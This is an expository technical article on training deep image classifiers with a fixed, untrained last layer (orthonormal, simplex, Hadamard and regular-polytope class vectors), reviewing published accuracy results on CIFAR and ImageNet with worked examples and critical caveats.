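# Fixing the last-layer classifier of a deep network without loss of accuracy: evidence and explanations

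## What the last layer does and what it means to fix it

A deep classifier is a neural network with many layers that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a set list of classes. All the layers but the last turn the raw input into a list of numbers that describes it. The last layer multiplies that list by a matrix to produce one score per class. Engineers normally train all the layers together. *Identity Matters in Deep Learning* (Hardt and Ma, 2018), which first circulated in 2016, instead gave an image classifier a random last layer that was never trained. Later experiments have found that leaving the last layer untrained often reduces accuracy little or not at all.

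### From input to loss

Everything before the last layer is the feature extractor. For each input it outputs a feature vector x, a list of d numbers, and d is the feature dimension. The last layer, the classifier, holds a matrix W with d rows and K columns, one column for each of the K classes. The column w_k is the class vector of class k. The score of that class, its logit, is

z_k = w_k · x + b_k

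where b_k is a single number, the bias, that raises or lowers class k whatever the input. For all classes at once this reads z = W^T x + b. A dot product equals the length of one vector times the length of the other times the cosine of the angle between them. So, as Pernici, Bruni and colleagues (2021), in *Regular Polytope Networks*, stress, a class scores high when its vector is long, when x is long, or when the two point the same way.

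The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The *Softmax Regression* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an example with three classes, cat, chicken and dog. Softmax converts their logits of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 into probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. Adding the same constant to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Multiplying all three logits by a number above 1 makes the probabilities more extreme but keeps their order.

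The usual measure of error in training is the cross-entropy loss, −log p_c, where c is the true class. In this example, the loss is 0.37 if the picture shows a chicken and 2.30 if it shows a dog.

### How the gradient gets past the last layer

Backpropagation computes how the loss changes with each weight in the network, starting at the output and moving back layer by layer. The gradient with respect to the logit for class k is p_k − y_k, where y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. For the chicken picture, the gradient is (0.21, −0.31, 0.10), so a training step raises the chicken logit and lowers the other two.

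Two separate calculations follow from these three numbers. The gradient for the class vector w_k is (p_k − y_k) x, and training uses it to update W. The gradient for the feature vector is Σ_k (p_k − y_k) w_k, and training uses it to update everything before W. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning*, split the second one into a pull and a push. A step against the gradient moves x by

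(1 − p_c) w_c − Σ_{k≠c} p_k w_k

that is, toward the class vector of the true class and away from the others, in proportion to the probability that each wrongly received. Backpropagation then multiplies this gradient by the Jacobian, the table of how each feature changes with each earlier weight, and that tells the optimiser how to change the feature extractor.

The second calculation uses W as a constant matrix, whether or not W will be updated afterwards. Fixing the classifier therefore means skipping the first calculation and keeping the second, which is what standard software does. A user of the deep learning library PyTorch worried in the forum thread *How does requires_grad work?* that freezing a layer would cut off the layers before it. The reply was that freezing switches off only the gradient for the layer's own weights, and that PyTorch still computes the gradient for the layer's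 input if an earlier layer needs it.

The one condition on W is that its columns, the class vectors w_k, are not all identical. The numbers p_k − y_k always add up to zero, so if the columns were identical, the sum over w_k would be zero and the feature extractor would receive no gradient. This rules out a matrix of zeros. Training changes x only along combinations of the columns, so the choice of columns determines the directions in which the features can move.

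### Orthonormal and simplex class vectors

One way to make the columns differ is to use an orthonormal classifier, in which every class vector has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others, so W^T W is the identity matrix. This requires at least as many dimensions as classes (d ≥ K). In *Fix Your Classifier*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018) suggest drawing a random matrix and using a singular value decomposition to extract perpendicular directions from it.

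Vectors can stand further apart than a right angle. For three classes, two dimensions are enough:

- w_1 = (1, 0)
- w_2 = (−1/2, 0.866)
- w_3 = (−1/2, −0.866)

Each of the three vectors has length 1, the three add up to zero, and the dot product of any two is −1/2, the cosine of 120 degrees. They point from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners. With four classes, the vectors point from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners, in three dimensions. The same construction for K classes is the simplex classifier, known in the literature as a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF. Its K vectors have equal length and fit into K − 1 dimensions, and the cosine between any two is −1/(K−1).

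*Maximum Class Separation as Inductive Bias in One Matrix* (Kasarla, Burghouts and colleagues, 2022) derives that cosine in one line. The vectors add up to zero, so the dot product of any one of them with the sum is zero. That dot product is also 1 (the vector with itself) plus K − 1 equal cosines, so each cosine is −1/(K−1). No arrangement of K unit vectors can have a largest cosine below this value. The squared length of their sum equals K plus all the cosines between different vectors, counted in both orders, and it cannot be negative, so the cosines must average at least −1/(K−1). *POUR* (2025), a paper on making trained models forget, includes a proof that the simplex is the only arrangement whose smallest angle reaches this limit.

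The advantage over right angles shrinks quickly as classes are added:

| Classes K | Cosine between class vectors | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1/2 | 120° |
| 4 | −1/3 | 109.5° |
| 10 | −1/9 | 96.4° |
| 100 | −1/99 | 90.6° |
| 1000 | −1/999 | 90.06° |

With many classes, it hardly matters whether one picks an orthonormal classifier or a simplex, as *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) points out. Under softmax, the two are even closer than their angles suggest. Subtracting the average of an orthonormal classifier's columns from every column gives a simplex with slightly shorter vectors. This shifts all the logits for an input by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. An orthonormal classifier is therefore equivalent to a simplex with unit-length vectors, except for a factor of √(K/(K−1)) in scale, which is 1.22 for three classes and 1.0005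 for a thousand. The simplex still needs one dimension fewer, and the angles can matter for losses other than softmax with cross-entropy.

Neither definition determines which way the vectors point. Rotating them all together preserves the angles between them, so there are infinitely many simplexes. The general formula in *Guiding Neural Collapse* (2024) therefore includes a rotation matrix U that can be chosen freely. U sets the orientation of the classifier, which Yang and colleagues choose at random.

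The three-class simplex is small enough to follow one training step by hand. Let its vectors stand for cat, chicken and dog in that order, with no biases, and let the feature extractor output x = (−0.17, 1.10) for a picture of a chicken. The logits are −0.17, 1.03 and −0.87. The gaps between them are the same as in the textbook example, so the probabilities are again 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The pull and push add up to 0.31 w_2 − 0.21 w_1 − 0.10 w_3, which is (−0.31, 0.36). If x could move freely by that whole amount it would land at (−0.48, 1.46), and the probability of chicken would rise from 0.69 to 0.82. The direction of x would turn from 99 degrees to 108, on its way to the 120 degrees at which the chicken vector points. (In a real network x moves only indirectly, through changes to the weights that produce it.)

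W did not change during this step. With a learned classifier, the step would also have moved the chicken vector toward x. Pernici and colleagues explain that features and class vectors normally turn toward each other, but with a fixed classifier only the features can turn.

### What a fixed classifier may still leave trainable

Every fixed classifier freezes the direction of each class vector, and therefore all the angles between the vectors. Most designs still train at least one of three smaller parts, so it helps to check which of them a given experiment kept.

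The first is a scale, one number α that multiplies all the logits before the softmax. Hoffer and colleagues need it because they normalize each feature vector to length 1. Every logit is then a cosine between −1 and 1, and that range is far too narrow for a thousand classes. Even a feature vector that points exactly along the right class vector gets a probability of only e/(e + 999), about 0.27%, so the loss cannot fall much below 5.9, compared with 6.9 for blind guessing. With α = 10 the same feature vector gets about 96%. Hoffer and colleagues train α along with the feature extractor, while Kasarla and colleagues choose the scale in advance. Pernici and colleagues instead leave the length of x free, so it scales the logits separately for each input.

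The papers also differ in how they treat the bias vector b. Hoffer and colleagues still train its K entries, while Pernici and colleagues set them to zero so that only angles separate the classes.

The third part is the most consequential. A fixed matrix may need a different number of features from the number the network supplies, so Pernici and colleagues put a trainable linear layer, which they call a junction layer, between the feature extractor and the fixed classifier. The width of this layer determines how much of a learned classifier's flexibility it restores. Suppose the features have 2048 dimensions, there are 1000 classes, and the fixed classifier is a simplex in 999 dimensions. The simplex can produce any logits that sum to zero, and because adding the same constant to every logit does not change the softmax, these logits cover every possible set of probabilities. A junction layer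 with 999 outputs and its own bias can therefore reproduce any learned classifier exactly. But it has 2,045,952 trainable weights, almost as many as the matrix that the fixed classifier replaces, so equal accuracy in this set-up would be weak evidence that a trained linear layer is dispensable. One of the fixed classifiers of Pernici and colleagues packs the thousand classes into only ten dimensions. Its junction layer has 20,480 weights and can reproduce very few learned classifiers, so equal accuracy there would be much stronger evidence.

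*Guiding Neural Collapse* steers training toward whichever simplex is nearest to the current features. Because this target moves during training, the method does not count as a fixed classifier, even if the end state looks similar.

### How much of a network the last layer is

ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network often used as a standard test case, produces 2048 features per image. ImageNet, the usual large benchmark for it, has 1000 classes, so W holds 2048 × 1000 = 2,048,000 weights. PyTorch's *resnet50* page lists 25,557,032 parameters for the whole network, so the last layer accounts for 8.01% of them, the share that Hoffer and colleagues report. The share grows with the number of classes. Hoffer and colleagues cite an internal Google dataset with more than 18,000 classes, for which the same 2048 features need over 36 million last-layer weights, more than 60% of the network's parameters.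 When W is fixed, its weights are no longer updated or sent between machines that train a model together. Fixing W does not by itself remove the need to multiply by it for every input.

Most of those 2,048,000 numbers specify only the orientation of the class vectors, which may not matter. The class vectors are a thousand points in a space of 2048 dimensions. The distances between the 1000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs of points determine the shape of the set. Another 2,048 numbers specify its position, which has no effect on the softmax. The remaining 1,546,452, about three quarters of the total, specify its orientation. If the feature extractor can rotate its output to match any orientation, training those numbers is redundant.

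Training could still, in principle, improve the shape, for instance by placing similar classes close together or giving some classes longer vectors than others. A fixed simplex allows neither, so the vector for "husky" is as far from the vector for "wolf" as from the vector for "teapot". But learned classifiers trained on equal numbers of examples per class tend to drift toward a simplex anyway, a pattern called neural collapse, which *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (2026) defines in its current form.

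## Image classifiers trained with a fixed orthonormal last layer

The earliest of these experiments predates the first description of neural collapse and was a side detail in a paper on another subject. Hardt and Ma wanted to show that a very simple network could perform competitively with more complex ones. They built an image classifier from residual blocks, which add a correction to their input instead of replacing it, and left out common training aids such as batch normalization (rescaling a layer's outputs with statistics from the current batch). They also proved that a network of this kind can fit almost any labelling of a training set if it has enough weights.

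Hardt and Ma tested the design on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 60,000 small colour photographs, 10,000 of them for testing, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. Their network had about 13.5 million weights and produced 256 features, which a random matrix that was never updated turned into logits. They write that fixing this matrix "slightly improved test error", perhaps because it has a regularizing effect, discouraging the network from fitting noise. But they give no figures for the same network with a trained last layer, so the improvement may be due to chance. The network's error was 6.38% on CIFAR-10 and 24.64% on CIFAR-100, slightly better than the 6.43% and 25.16% of the original residual networks, which differed from it in several other ways. On CIFAR-10 the fixed matrix held 2,560 weights, about 0.02% of the total.

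Results were worse on ImageNet, where a variant of the 34-layer residual network with 35.7 million trainable weights had an error of 35.29%, against 25.03% for the original. The variant underfit, meaning that it did poorly even on its training images, and Hardt and Ma suggest that a larger model would do better. They had also removed batch normalization, so the ten-point increase in error is weak evidence about the effect of freezing the last layer.

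### How Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry built their classifier

Hoffer and colleagues trained existing networks with their usual recipes, but replaced the last-layer weights W with a fixed random orthonormal matrix and divided each feature vector by its length. They argue that because the class vectors and features all have length 1, the network no longer has to adjust to changes in scale and trains faster.

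But without a scale, the normalized logits span too narrow a range for the softmax, and training stalls. With a thousand classes, the gradient with respect to the true class's logit is −0.9973 when the feature vector points exactly along its class vector and −0.9996 when it points exactly the opposite way. Because the gradient is nearly the same in both cases, training cannot focus on the images that still need correcting.

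Multiplying the logits by a scale α solves this. If a feature vector lies on its class vector, the probability of the true class is

p_c = e^α / (e^α + K − 1)

and it reaches 99% when α = ln(99(K − 1)). That is 6.8 for ten classes, 9.2 for a hundred and 11.5 for a thousand. Since the best constant may differ between networks and datasets, Hoffer and colleagues let training find it.

Hoffer and colleagues saw α grow with the logarithm of training time. The length of learned class vectors grows the same way, which Soudry and Hoffer, together with Nathan Srebro, had just explained as a drift toward the widest possible margin between classes. A short calculation gives the same curve for α. When the features are well aligned, the loss is ln(1 + (K − 1)e^(−α)), or about (K − 1)e^(−α) once α is large. The slope of the loss is about the same size, so each training step raises α by an amount proportional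 to e^(−α). As a result, α grows logarithmically, and each doubling of the number of steps adds about 0.69 to it. Weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights toward zero and which Hoffer and colleagues also apply to α, slows the growth further.

Learning the scale α is convenient but not necessary. On CIFAR-10, a 56-layer residual network was about as accurate with α fixed at 1 or 10 as with a learned α. At α = 1, the softmax gives the correct class a probability of only 23% even when the feature vector lies exactly on its class vector, but accuracy depends only on which logit is largest. Hoffer and colleagues also trained with a loss computed directly from the cosines, without a softmax or scale, and accuracy was slightly lower.

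In ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the last layer thus keeps 1,001 trainable numbers, one scale and a thousand biases, out of the original 2,049,000.

### Hadamard matrices

A random orthonormal matrix takes up as much memory as a learned one. To avoid this, Hoffer and colleagues suggest a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix that contains only +1 and −1 and whose rows are all perpendicular. Qian, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Fully Connected Output Layers in Convolutional Networks?*, describe a way to build one. It starts from the single entry 1 and doubles the matrix repeatedly by laying four copies in a square and flipping the signs of the bottom-right copy. Two doublings give these rows:

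- (1, 1, 1, 1)
- (1, −1, 1, −1)
- (1, 1, −1, −1)
- (1, −1, −1, 1)

Any two rows agree in two places and differ in the other two, so their dot product is zero. Eleven doublings give a matrix with 2,048 rows, and a thousand of these can serve as the class vectors for ResNet-50.

Each entry needs one bit instead of the usual 32, which reduces the layer from about 8 megabytes to a quarter of a megabyte. A program can also generate the entries from the rule and store nothing. Because every entry is +1 or −1, the layer only adds and subtracts and needs no multiplications. For ResNet-50 that saves about two million multiplications per image out of roughly four billion, so the speedup is tiny. The saving matters more in small networks with many classes. With more classes than features, however, this construction repeats class vectors.

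The learned bias is important because the first row is all +1s. Residual networks end in a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so their features are never negative. The dot product of a feature vector with the first row is the sum of its features, and a row that contains −1s can never give a higher total. Without biases, no class could outscore the one assigned the first row, so training has to lower that class's bias for the network to predict the other classes.

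### Accuracy on CIFAR and ImageNet

Hoffer and colleagues report validation accuracy, in percent, for five networks. In DenseNet, each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers. ShuffleNet is a small network for phones and similar devices.

| Network | Dataset | Learned classifier | Fixed classifier | Share of parameters fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10 | 93.03 | 93.14 | 0.07% |
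| DenseNet (k = 12) | CIFAR-100 | 77.73 | 77.67 | 4.2% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 75.3 | 75.3 | 8.01% |
| DenseNet-169 | ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.0 | 11.76% |
| ShuffleNet | ImageNet | 65.9 | 65.4 | 52.56% |

The differences are small. On CIFAR-10 the fixed classifier got 11 more images right out of 10,000, and on CIFAR-100 it got 6 fewer. The largest gap on ImageNet, for ShuffleNet, is 250 of the 50,000 validation images. Retraining the same network from a different random start can easily change its accuracy by a few tenths of a point, so none of the first four rows shows a real difference.

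Some rows are more informative than others. The ResNet-56 classifier has only 640 weights, so freezing them was unlikely to do much harm. ShuffleNet is the hardest test because more than half of its parameters are in the classifier. Freezing them left 0.86 million trainable parameters for 1.2 million training images, whereas modern networks usually have far more parameters than examples. Even so, ShuffleNet lost only half a point of accuracy.

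ShuffleNet's classifier has 0.96 million weights for 1,000 classes, which means the network has 960 features. At most 960 vectors can be perpendicular to one another in 960 dimensions, so this classifier cannot have been strictly orthonormal. Hoffer and colleagues also report, without giving numbers, that a MobileNet with 512 features and a reduced residual network with 256 both matched a learned classifier on ImageNet.

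### The higher training error on CIFAR-10

Hoffer and colleagues trained ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 with a learned classifier and with a fixed one. The network with the learned classifier made considerably fewer mistakes on the training images, but the two were equally accurate on the validation images.

They conjecture that normalizing the feature vectors makes the labels of difficult images harder to learn. An ordinary network can lower its loss on an image by lengthening that image's feature vector, which multiplies all the logits and makes the probabilities more extreme. After normalization, every feature vector has length 1 and all images share one α, so the network cannot do this for individual images. Because this affects particular training images, it should raise the training error without changing the validation error.

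The conjecture is plausible but incomplete. Apart from the effect of the biases, lengthening a feature vector doesn't change which logit is largest, so it cannot by itself correct a wrong answer. It could help indirectly if the images that the network already classifies correctly get longer feature vectors, because their loss then falls almost to zero and the difficult images dominate the gradient. Hoffer and colleagues did not test this.

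If this explanation is right, the higher training error comes from normalizing the features, not from freezing W, and a learned classifier with normalized features should have it too. On ImageNet, the two classifiers had about the same accuracy on both training and validation images. That would fit the explanation, because these networks still misclassify many ImageNet training images, so the freedom to memorize the last few matters less.

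### Weaknesses of the comparison

The table's accuracies for learned classifiers come from the original report on each network, while Hoffer and colleagues trained the networks with fixed classifiers themselves. Differences in software or small training details could therefore hide a loss of accuracy or create one. They trained both versions only for the CIFAR-10 experiment, and they report no repeated runs. Their fixed networks also differ from the originals in normalization and in the learned scale, so the table can't isolate the effect of freezing the classifier.

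Qian and colleagues offer a partial check. In their fixed orthonormal classifier they changed nothing but W, so there is no normalization and no separate scale. They also tested a Hadamard classifier with a learned scale, and an identity classifier, which amounts to deleting the last layer and using the averaged outputs of the last convolutional layer as the logits. For CIFAR-100 they trained the learned baselines themselves. The accuracies are again in percent:

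| Network and data | Features | Classes | Learned | Fixed orthonormal | Fixed Hadamard | Fixed identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 342 | 100 | 77.61 | 76.68 | 75.84 | 76.90 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 100 | 69.46 | 68.61 | – | – |
| ResNet-32, part of CIFAR-100 | 64 | 64 | 73.94 | 73.92 | 73.97 | 74.25 |
| ResNet-18, part of ImageNet | 512 | 512 | 77.87 | 77.29 | 76.33 | 77.59 |
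| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 512 | 1000 | 69.76 | 66.48 | – | – |

Qian and colleagues could not reproduce the 77.67% accuracy that Hoffer and colleagues reported with DenseNet, even with the original code. Their Hadamard classifier reached 75.84%, while their learned baseline was close to the published one. The side effect of the all-ones row may be part of the reason. The feature count may also matter. The DenseNet has 342 features, but the size of a Hadamard matrix has to be a multiple of 4, and cutting a larger one down to 342 columns leaves the class vectors only roughly perpendicular. The orthonormal classifier has neither problem but still lost 0.93 points. That gap could be partly due to chance, since each result comes from one run on 10,000 test images.

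ResNet-18 lost 3.3 points on the full ImageNet, which is too much to be chance. The accuracy with a learned layer comes from PyTorch's published model here, but the bigger difference from the other experiments is that there are almost twice as many classes as features. The class vectors therefore cannot all be perpendicular, and a fixed matrix makes some of them overlap whether or not the classes resemble each other. This conflicts with Hoffer and colleagues' finding that a MobileNet with 512 features lost nothing. They used normalized features and a learned scale, which may have prevented the loss, or the two architectures may respond differently. Nobody seems to have tested both methods on the same network.

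The identity classifier did better than the other fixed classifiers in every comparison, and Qian and colleagues conclude that specially designed matrices have no advantage over removing the layer. But without that layer, the last convolutional layer has to produce the class scores, and it is still trainable. Removing the classifier from their smallest network, a half-width ShuffleNet v2, cut its parameters by about 75% and lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 60.55% to 53.06%. On a subset of 100 classes, the same change raised accuracy from 72.94% to 74.42%, which Qian and colleagues take as a sign that the reduced network was too small for 1,000 classes.

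### Normalization can hide the cost of freezing

Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse by Design*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 500 epochs (passes through the training set). An ordinary learned classifier reached 75.4% accuracy. A learned classifier with normalized features, normalized class vectors, a preset scale and no bias reached 76.4%. This second network resembles the design of Hoffer and colleagues, except that its classifier is learned rather than frozen. If normalization helped Hoffer and colleagues as much, freezing W could have lowered their accuracy by about a point, despite the tie at 75.3% on the same architecture.

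A fixed simplex in the same experiments reached 75.4%, level with the ordinary network and a point behind the normalized one. It isn't a clean measure of freezing either, because Koromilas and colleagues trained it with a different loss, which pulls each feature vector toward its own class vector and leaves out the push away from the others. They used one random seed and reported the best of three batch sizes for each method. On the smaller datasets normalization gained much less:

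| Dataset | Learned, ordinary | Fixed simplex | Learned, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.1 | 72.1 | 72.4 |
| ImageNet-100 | 84.4 | 84.5 | 84.4 |
| ImageNet | 75.4 | 75.4 | 76.4 |

An experiment that changed only the classifier supports the same conclusion. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) compares two VGG17 networks, an older convolutional design, trained on 100 classes of ImageNet. The error was 12.62% with a learned classifier and 13.56% with a fixed simplex, a difference of 47 images out of 5,000, based on one run of each. Both networks had an unusual projector of frozen simplex layers between the feature extractor and the classifier, which makes fixing the classifier harder than in the usual case.

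### Vision transformers

All the networks so far are convolutional. Vision transformers, a leading alternative, cut an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with the others. In *Leveraging Intermediate Neural Collapse with Simplex ETFs for Efficient Deep Neural Networks*, Liu (2024) trained a small vision transformer with three blocks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Its accuracy was 89.80% with a learned last layer and 90.03% with a fixed simplex.

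This result is weak evidence about larger models. The frozen layer held 5,120 of the network's 9.5 million weights. When Liu also froze the feedforward layers inside the blocks, about two thirds of all the weights, accuracy was still 89.78%. A simple five-layer network with 152,586 weights, about sixty times fewer, got 89.58% on the same pictures, so the dataset is too easy to show how much freezing a layer reduces accuracy.

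Shen, Sun and Wei (2023) come closer to a real test in *Equiangular Basis Vectors*. They preset nearly perpendicular class vectors and trained several networks on ImageNet, including the small transformer Swin-T. They report that their method outperforms an ordinary learned classifier. The method also compares inputs with class vectors by angle, so the comparison with the learned classifier again changes both normalization and freezing.

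Nobody appears to have published a replication in 2025 or 2026 that tests a fixed orthonormal classifier on a vision transformer at the scale of ImageNet or above. Besides its scale, such a test would be useful because vision transformers usually end in layer normalization, which already keeps the length of the feature vector nearly constant. Models with learned and fixed classifiers would therefore start out much more alike than in the experiments of Hoffer and colleagues.

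## Last layers built from regular polytopes

Hoffer and colleagues drew random class vectors at right angles to each other, which requires at least as many dimensions as classes. *Fix Your Features* (Pernici, Bruni and colleagues, 2019) instead placed the vectors at the corners of a regular polytope, a shape that generalizes the square and the cube to any number of dimensions. In 2021 Pernici and colleagues tested this design, called Regular Polytope Networks (RePoNet), on larger networks and on ImageNet.

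### Three shapes

The Tammes problem is to place K points on a sphere in d dimensions so that the closest two are as far apart as possible. It has no simple solution for most combinations of K and d. Even on an ordinary sphere, eight points can be placed further apart than the corners of a cube. Pernici and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing d so that a regular polytope has at least K corners. There are five regular polytopes in three dimensions, six in four, and only three in each higher dimension: the simplex, the orthoplex and the hypercube.

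To build a simplex, take the d unit vectors along the axes, which all lie √2 apart, and add the point α(1, 1, …, 1) with α = (1 − √(d+1))/d, which is √2 away from each of them. Then subtract the average of all d + 1 points and stretch each result to length 1. For d = 2 this gives (0.97, −0.26), (−0.26, 0.97) and (−0.71, −0.71), an equilateral triangle. (The printed formula has only d − 1 axis vectors, but its α is correct for d of them.)

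The corners of an orthoplex are the axis vectors and their opposites, ±e_1, ±e_2, and so on, which form an octahedron in three dimensions. Each vector is at 90 degrees to all the others except its opposite. Among more than d + 1 vectors in d dimensions, at least one pair must be at 90 degrees or less, so no arrangement of d + 2 to 2d vectors has a larger minimum angle than vectors taken from the orthoplex.

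The corners of the cube are all the vectors of d entries that are each +1 or −1, divided by √d to give them length 1. The cube has far more corners than the other two shapes, but its corners are much closer together.

| Shape | Classes that fit in d dimensions | Smallest angle | d and angle for 10 classes | For 100 classes | For 1000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | d + 1 | arccos(−1/d) | 9, 96.4° | 99, 90.6° | 999, 90.06° |
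| Orthoplex | 2d | 90° | 5, 90° | 50, 90° | 500, 90° |
| Cube | 2^d | arccos((d−2)/d) | 4, 60° | 7, 44.4° | 10, 36.9° |

The biases are zero and the class vectors have equal length, so the network predicts the class whose vector is closest in angle to the feature vector. With the orthoplex, the position and sign of the feature vector's largest entry in absolute value determine the class. With the cube, the signs of all d entries determine it.

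For the cube, the softmax also splits into separate parts. If all 2^d corners take part, the probability of the corner with signs s_1, …, s_d is

p = Π_j 1 / (1 + exp(−2 s_j x_j / √d))

Each factor is the probability of one yes/no answer, so the cross-entropy loss is the sum of d separate yes/no losses. On ImageNet the network learns to answer ten questions, each of which divides the thousand classes into two large groups, and one wrong answer gives the wrong class. The numbering of the classes determines the groups, so the classes in a group need not have anything in common. Pernici and colleagues call the cube the hardest of the three to optimize and attribute this to the small angles between its class vectors.

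### Stationary features and empty corners

A fixed classifier determines where each class will end up before training starts, whereas with a learned classifier the features and class vectors move together during training and their final positions can't be known in advance. Pernici and colleagues call the features produced with a fixed classifier stationary, meaning that the average direction of each class's features stays constant. They illustrate this with a network that reduces images of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) to two-dimensional features, with the ten class vectors fixed at the corners of a regular ten-sided polygon. The class averages follow their fixed vectors from the beginning of training, while in a network with a learned classifier their directions drift along with the class vectors. The two networks are about equally accurate, at 99.24% and 99.21%.

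The claim that features are "strictly stationary" during training has little theoretical support. Pernici and colleagues point out that the softmax formula looks like a comparison of K bell curves on a sphere, each centred on a class vector, with the length of the feature vector setting their width. This interprets the loss but doesn't describe how features move during training. The claim is also too strong, because an untrained network's features have not yet turned toward their class vectors. A symmetry argument supports the weaker claim that features don't settle to one side of their class vector if every corner of the polytope belongs to a class, because the pushes from the other class vectors then balance.

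The balance is lost when some corners have no class. For example, assigning 100 classes to the corners of a seven-dimensional cube leaves 28 of the 128 corners empty. Pernici and colleagues keep the empty corners in the softmax as virtual classes, which have a logit but no training examples. They show the effect by training on only the digits 0 to 3 with the ten-sided polygon, where the features lie away from the six corners that are virtual classes.

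Suppose the digits' vectors are at 0, 36, 72 and 108 degrees. Without virtual classes, digit 0 has neighbours on one side only, and their push would turn its features as much as 72 degrees away from their own vector as they grow longer. With virtual classes, all ten corners are in the softmax, so digit 0 has neighbours on both sides and its features stay in place. This makes the final position of the features predictable, which is useful when engineers later retrain a model and want to keep using stored features. Biondi (2024) proves a theorem about the fixed simplex for this case.

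### Shuffling the labels

A fixed classifier can't rearrange its vectors, so a bad match between classes and corners might ruin training. This is hardly a concern with the simplex, because all its angles are equal and swapping two classes amounts to a rotation or reflection. It matters more on a cube, where "cat" and "dog" may share an edge or sit at opposite corners. Hoffer and colleagues had tried only one arrangement.

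Pernici and colleagues therefore drew 500 random assignments of classes to cube corners for each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and trained a new network for each assignment for 200 epochs. This took five days on an Nvidia DGX-1 server. All 1,500 networks converged, and the researchers report that accuracy hardly depended on the assignment.

The test is good evidence that disastrous assignments are rare. If 0.6% of assignments were disastrous, a sample of 500 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The test is weaker evidence about smaller differences between assignments. Pernici and colleagues plot the average accuracy with a 95% confidence interval. If that interval is for the average, it is about 22 times narrower than the spread among individual networks, which is visible only in the 20 individual curves they plot for each dataset.

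More importantly, the test only compares random assignments with one another. A hundred classes have about 10^158 possible orders, and 500 random draws will almost certainly miss the few that put similar classes on neighbouring corners. A learned classifier can do better than a fixed one with randomly assigned classes. On CIFAR-100 with seven dimensions, ResNet-50 reached 74.96% accuracy with a learned classifier and 67.27% with the cube. The gap was similar for two other modern networks, but two older VGG networks showed none.

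Evron, Onn and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Codeword-to-Class Assignments in Error-Correcting Codes*, tested every assignment of codewords to classes on small problems. They gave each of ten classes a codeword of +1s and −1s and trained one simple yes/no classifier for each position, much as with the cube but without a shared deep network. Ten classes can be divided into two groups in only 512 ways, so 512 classifiers were enough to assemble all 3.6 million assignments. With linear classifiers and a random code of length 8, accuracy on MNIST ranged from about 77% for the worst assignment to 88.5% for the best. The best assignments gave similar codewords to similar classes. Accuracy varied much less with a Hadamard code, in which all pairs of codewords are equally far apart.

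A deep network can move classes around before they reach the last layer, whereas a linear classifier has to take the images as they are. That is probably why Pernici and colleagues saw so little variation. But which class gets which vector still matters when the feature space has few dimensions. In *Hyperspherical Classification with Dynamic Label-to-Prototype Assignment*, Saadabadi, Dabouei and colleagues (2024) kept the class vectors fixed but used an algorithm after each epoch to match the classes to the vectors that best fitted their current average features. On CIFAR-100 this raised accuracy considerably when d was far below 100, and the benefit shrank as d grew and the angles between the vectors became more equal.

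Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon*, compared models whose class vectors had the same angles between them but differed in rotation or in which class got which vector. All the models fitted their training data as well as possible, yet they generalized very differently. The paper proves a theorem that accounts for the effect of reassigning classes but has no explanation for the effect of rotation. The finding about reassignment contradicts the permutation test, and a direct comparison on the same networks would be needed to resolve the disagreement.

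### Accuracy on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Pernici and colleagues compared each polytope with a learned classifier that received the same number of features. They trained both themselves with the same recipe, which avoids a weakness of the comparison by Hoffer and colleagues, who took their baselines from other papers. The table gives accuracy in percent for ResNet-50 and for EfficientNet-B2, a smaller and more accurate network. The last row shows each network at its original width with no junction layer.

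| Class vectors | d | ResNet-50, fixed | ResNet-50, learned | EfficientNet-B2, fixed | EfficientNet-B2, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 10 | 63.44 | 68.82 | 75.62 | 77.42 |
| Orthoplex | 500 | 73.71 | 73.67 | 80.07 | 79.27 |
| Simplex | 999 | 74.13 | 73.96 | 80.61 | 79.36 |
| Hadamard | 2048 or 1408 | 74.07 | 74.11 | 79.74 | 80.57 |

The simplex and orthoplex match or beat the learned classifier in every pair. On EfficientNet-B2, the simplex scores 1.25 points higher than a learned classifier with an extra layer in front of it, but the original network without this layer reaches 80.57%, practically the same as the simplex. Similarly, on SE-ResNeXt-50, the simplex leads the learned classifier of the same width by 2.26 points but the original network by only 0.30. The extra layer sometimes lowers a learned classifier's accuracy, and comparisons with that classifier then overstate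 the polytopes' advantage.

The cube loses accuracy both because its features have only ten dimensions and because its class vectors are fixed, and the table separates the two effects. On ResNet-50, narrowing the features to ten dimensions lowers a learned classifier's accuracy by 5.29 points, and fixing the class vectors lowers it by another 5.38. On EfficientNet-B2, the drops are 3.15 and 1.80 points. Pernici and colleagues take the smaller loss on the better network as a sign that a stronger feature extractor can take over more of the classification. They may be right, but the two networks also differed in optimizer, data augmentation and training length.

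The cube can be read as ten yes/no questions. If mistakes on them were independent, even an accuracy of 63.44% would require the network to answer each one correctly 95.5% of the time.

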